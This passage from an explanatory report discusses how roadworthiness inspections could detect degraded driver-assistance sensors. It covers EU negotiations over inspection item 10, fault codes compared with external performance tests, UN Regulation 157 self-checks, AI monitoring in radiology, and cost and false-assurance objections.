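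The proposal, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Annexes to the proposal for a Directive* (2026), distinguishes four things an inspector can examine. Fitment is whether the right parts and software are present. Condition is whether they are undamaged and indicate no failure. Functioning is whether they respond correctly when activated. Performance is whether a measured value meets a limit, for example when the inspector activates a safety system and measures it with external test equipment.

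EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both have drafted their own versions of item 10. For automatic emergency braking, the two versions list the same reasons for failing a car:

| Reason for failure | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| A part is missing | Looking at the car |
| A part is damaged or a sensor is obviously misaligned | Looking at the car |
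| The wiring is damaged | Looking at the car |
| The software version is wrong or its integrity check fails | The car's electronic interface |
| A warning device shows a malfunction | The car's diagnosis of itself |
| The interface indicates a failure | The car's diagnosis of itself |
| The system doesn't operate or operates implausibly | Depends on how the inspector tests it |
| Another failure | Depends on the failure |

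Both versions specify a visual inspection, supplemented by the electronic interface where the car's design allows it and the data are available. Neither prescribes a target or a radar simulator for emergency braking. An inspector could fail a car because the system doesn't operate, but it is difficult to trigger emergency braking in a test hall without a real or simulated obstacle.

The word "obviously" also limits the check for misalignment. If a sensor 10 centimetres wide turns by one degree, one edge moves only 1.7 millimetres relative to the other. Few inspectors would notice that, especially if the sensor is behind a bumper, but a one-degree error matters on the road.

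An inspector who checked every car's software version would find any that had missed an update, such as the one Tesla made to its visibility monitor, if the manufacturer supplied a list of the correct versions.

### What the governments objected to

The Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the Council meeting (Transport, Telecommunications and Energy)* (2025) records why the governments wanted less than the Commission proposed. At a meeting in June 2025, most ministers thought several points didn't balance costs and benefits, including the new driver-assistance tests, which need manufacturers' data, and yearly inspections for cars over ten years old. In the working group, delegations also worried about the capacity of test centres, the burden on owners of older cars, and the training inspectors would need. Some pointed out that type-approval rules make only a few of the 62 systems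 compulsory.

The Council's compromise combines some of the 62 systems with other test items, makes some tests voluntary and deletes others. For example, it puts lane keeping, lane changing and automated lane keeping under a single item on assisted steering. It also drops yearly inspections for older cars. In the study that CITA reported, the estimated benefits of these inspections exceeded their costs.

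Parliament's version also deletes some systems, such as adaptive air deflectors, but keeps a separate item for automated driving systems. It would require inspectors to check whether a car has an outstanding recall, while the Council would leave that check to each country. If a defective visibility monitor led to a recall in Europe, inspectors would find more of the unrepaired cars under Parliament's version.

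The Council's working document of 15 June 2026 still showed the three institutions' versions separately. The Council wants to give countries three years after adoption to apply the new rules. Even if the institutions had agreed by the end of 2026, inspectors in some countries might not have started using the new item 10 until late 2029.

### Fault codes or measurements

Whether these inspections find undetected degradation depends mainly on what the inspector relies on. Suppose 200 cars in a fleet of 10,000 have harmful degradation. In 60 of them, a warning lamp is on. Another 40 have stored a fault code without lighting a lamp, and the other 100 have registered nothing. An external performance test, such as one with simulated pedestrians, detects 80% of degraded cars regardless of what they have registered:

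| Inspection | Degraded cars found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lamps | 60 | 140 |
| Warning lamps and fault codes | 100 | 100 |
| External performance test | 160 | 40 |
| All three | 180 | 20 |

The share of degraded cars that the combination finds is

r + (1 − r) × s

where r is the share that the cars have registered themselves and s is the sensitivity of the external test for the rest. Without an external test, s is zero and the inspection can never find more than r. By definition, it finds no undetected degradation at all, because a car with a stored code has registered its problem. Reading the codes is still worthwhile. It is cheap, and in this example 40 owners learn of a fault that their cars had recorded without telling them.

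The Virginia Tech tests suggest that r can be low. An inspector who relied on the dashboard would probably have passed Vehicle 1 even with the radar panels that stopped it from braking, although the car may have stored codes that the researchers didn't report.

An inspection based on fault codes also gives manufacturers an incentive to make their monitors less sensitive. A car with a sensitive monitor records more faults and so fails more often than a car with no monitor, which always passes. Owners would notice which models kept failing, and manufacturers could respond by raising their alarm thresholds. Regulators could prevent this by measuring the monitor's sensitivity when they approve a model, or by testing performance without relying on the monitor.

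### Continuous checks under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 already requires cars with automated lane keeping systems to check their own perception continuously. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without constant supervision. A system for speeds up to 60 km/h must detect what is ahead at a distance of at least 46 metres, and systems for higher speeds need a longer range. The manufacturer declares the range, and an independent testing organisation verifies it on a track.

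A detection range of 46 metres leaves a reasonable margin. A car travelling at 60 km/h that starts to brake half a second after detecting a stationary obstacle must decelerate at about 3.7 m/s² to stop in time. If a film halved the range, the car would have to decelerate at 9.5 m/s², which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road.

The regulation also sets requirements that apply after approval. The system must have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten its detection range. It must also check itself continuously for failures and confirm that it still performs as required. For example, the regulation suggests checking that the system has detected at least one object at its full declared range since the car started.

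The check in that example requires positive evidence that the sensor can see far enough, whereas most monitors treat a sensor as healthy until they detect a problem. A thick film that cut the range to 30 metres would prevent the confirmation, even if the monitor had never encountered film before. But the object could be a large lorry, which is visible through haze that would hide a pedestrian. In a car that combines sensors, the radar might detect the lorry while the camera saw nothing. The check would be stronger if each sensor had to confirm its own range with objects of different sizes.

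Manufacturers also have to provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below the minimum during the vehicle's life. This evidence is a forecast, because they provide it at approval, when no car of that model is old. Fleck and colleagues point out that each vehicle's exposure is different, which limits how far anyone can trust it. A periodic inspection with a target at 46 metres could test the forecast on ten-year-old cars.

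### Rules for AI in radiology

Hospitals face the same three questions about timing. In the United States, federal rules require clinics to test mammography machines with a phantom, but no comparable federal rule requires them to test the AI that reads the images.

In 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand went further in a joint statement on buying, installing and monitoring AI. The statement recommends that hospitals measure how well a product works on their own patients before using it, to get a baseline for later comparisons. It also recommends that they keep monitoring the product and evaluate it again when something relevant changes, such as the scanner. The US rule for drivers similarly requires a new examination after an illness or injury.

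A small hospital may have too few cancer cases to establish a reliable baseline. Suppose an AI finds 90 of 100 cancers at acceptance and 80 of 100 different ones after a scanner is replaced. With so few cases, the true decline could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. If 8 in 1,000 women who attend screening have cancer, finding 100 new cases takes 12,500 examinations. A hospital can detect a change much sooner by also recording the distribution of the AI's scores at acceptance and monitoring it for drift.

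The societies can only recommend these steps, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose duties, mostly on device manufacturers. Two FDA documents address how AI devices perform after release, but neither is binding. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor this performance. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure it in hospitals, including which signs of drift should lead to a new evaluation.

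Monitoring is harder because responsibility is divided between the manufacturer and the hospital. A hospital that updates its scanner's software can't see how the model works, and the manufacturer, which knows the model, may not learn of the update. The Mayo Clinic's alert for new scanner models solves part of this problem, and a rule could require hospitals to pass such alerts on to the manufacturer.

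### Cost and access to data

Of the objections, cost worried European ministers most. If an external perception test added €10 to each of 10 million car inspections a year, it would cost €100 million annually. If preventing one injury crash is worth €200,000, the test would have to prevent 500 a year to cover its cost, or one for every 20,000 cars inspected. Nobody knows whether it would prevent that many, because nobody has measured how many cars have harmful degradation.

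Some delegations argued that technical defects rarely cause accidents. This argument is weaker for sensors than for brakes and tyres. An investigator can measure a worn tyre after a crash, but a car that failed to brake automatically may show no damage except from the crash, and the driver is blamed for not braking. Crash statistics would contain few sensor defects even if such defects were common.

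Regulators can also reduce the cost by requiring a test only after work that can disturb a sensor, such as replacing a windscreen or repairing a bumper. That would affect far fewer cars than a yearly test of every car. Legal 500 lists an NHTSA workshop, planned for 10 December 2026, on how aftermarket modifications affect driver assistance systems.

Access to manufacturers' data is a harder problem. The Council says electronic systems are difficult to test because inspectors need that data to interpret how a car reacts, and it leaves the details of how the data will be shared to later legislation. Manufacturers may resist sharing the data because competitors could use it, as Tesla argued about its replies to NHTSA.

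An inspector can avoid most of this by testing only what the car does, such as whether it brakes for a dummy. But counting hits and misses takes dozens of targets, whereas a few trials may be enough if the car reports the distance at which it first detected the dummy. Inspectors would need only a standard list of detected objects and their distances, not the manufacturer's source code or training data. That seems a reasonable compromise, although the inspector should still set the target and the pass mark. If the manufacturer supplies both the measurement and the limit, the inspector is just repeating the manufacturer's verdict, which the Swiss roads office wanted to avoid.

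### Outdated tests and false assurance

Critics can also argue that any test written into law will soon be out of date. Windscreen standard 103, for example, still refers to test procedures from 1964 and 1967, because NHTSA has not yet finalised its update. A vision test written for today's cameras could stay in force for as long, and manufacturers might have to keep passing it with sensors that work quite differently.

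The best protection is to specify the result and leave the technology open, as the brake standard does with stopping distances. "Detects a dark-clothed pedestrian at 46 metres in fog of a given density" could apply to a camera, a radar or a sensor not yet invented. However, Morrison wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, which is hard to combine with randomly chosen targets. A regulator could publish the range of distances, clothing and fog densities, but choose the combinations on the day of the test.

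False assurance may be the most serious objection. In the invented fleet, 2% of cars are degraded. After an inspection of lamps and fault codes, about 1% of the cars that pass are still degraded. A certificate that lists "driver assistance" as passed would encourage their owners to rely more on degraded systems. Adding the external test reduces the figure to about 0.2%, but that test took place in a dry hall and so did not cover wet conditions.

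A certificate can say what the inspector measured, for example "no stored faults; detection range not tested". Refusing to test wouldn't help, since owners without a certificate mostly assume that their cars are fine anyway. Drivers' medical certificates in the United States already state similar limits, since they have an expiry date and can require the holder to wear glasses. For a car with a weak camera, a certificate could allow manual driving but require the owner to have the camera repaired before using automated steering again.
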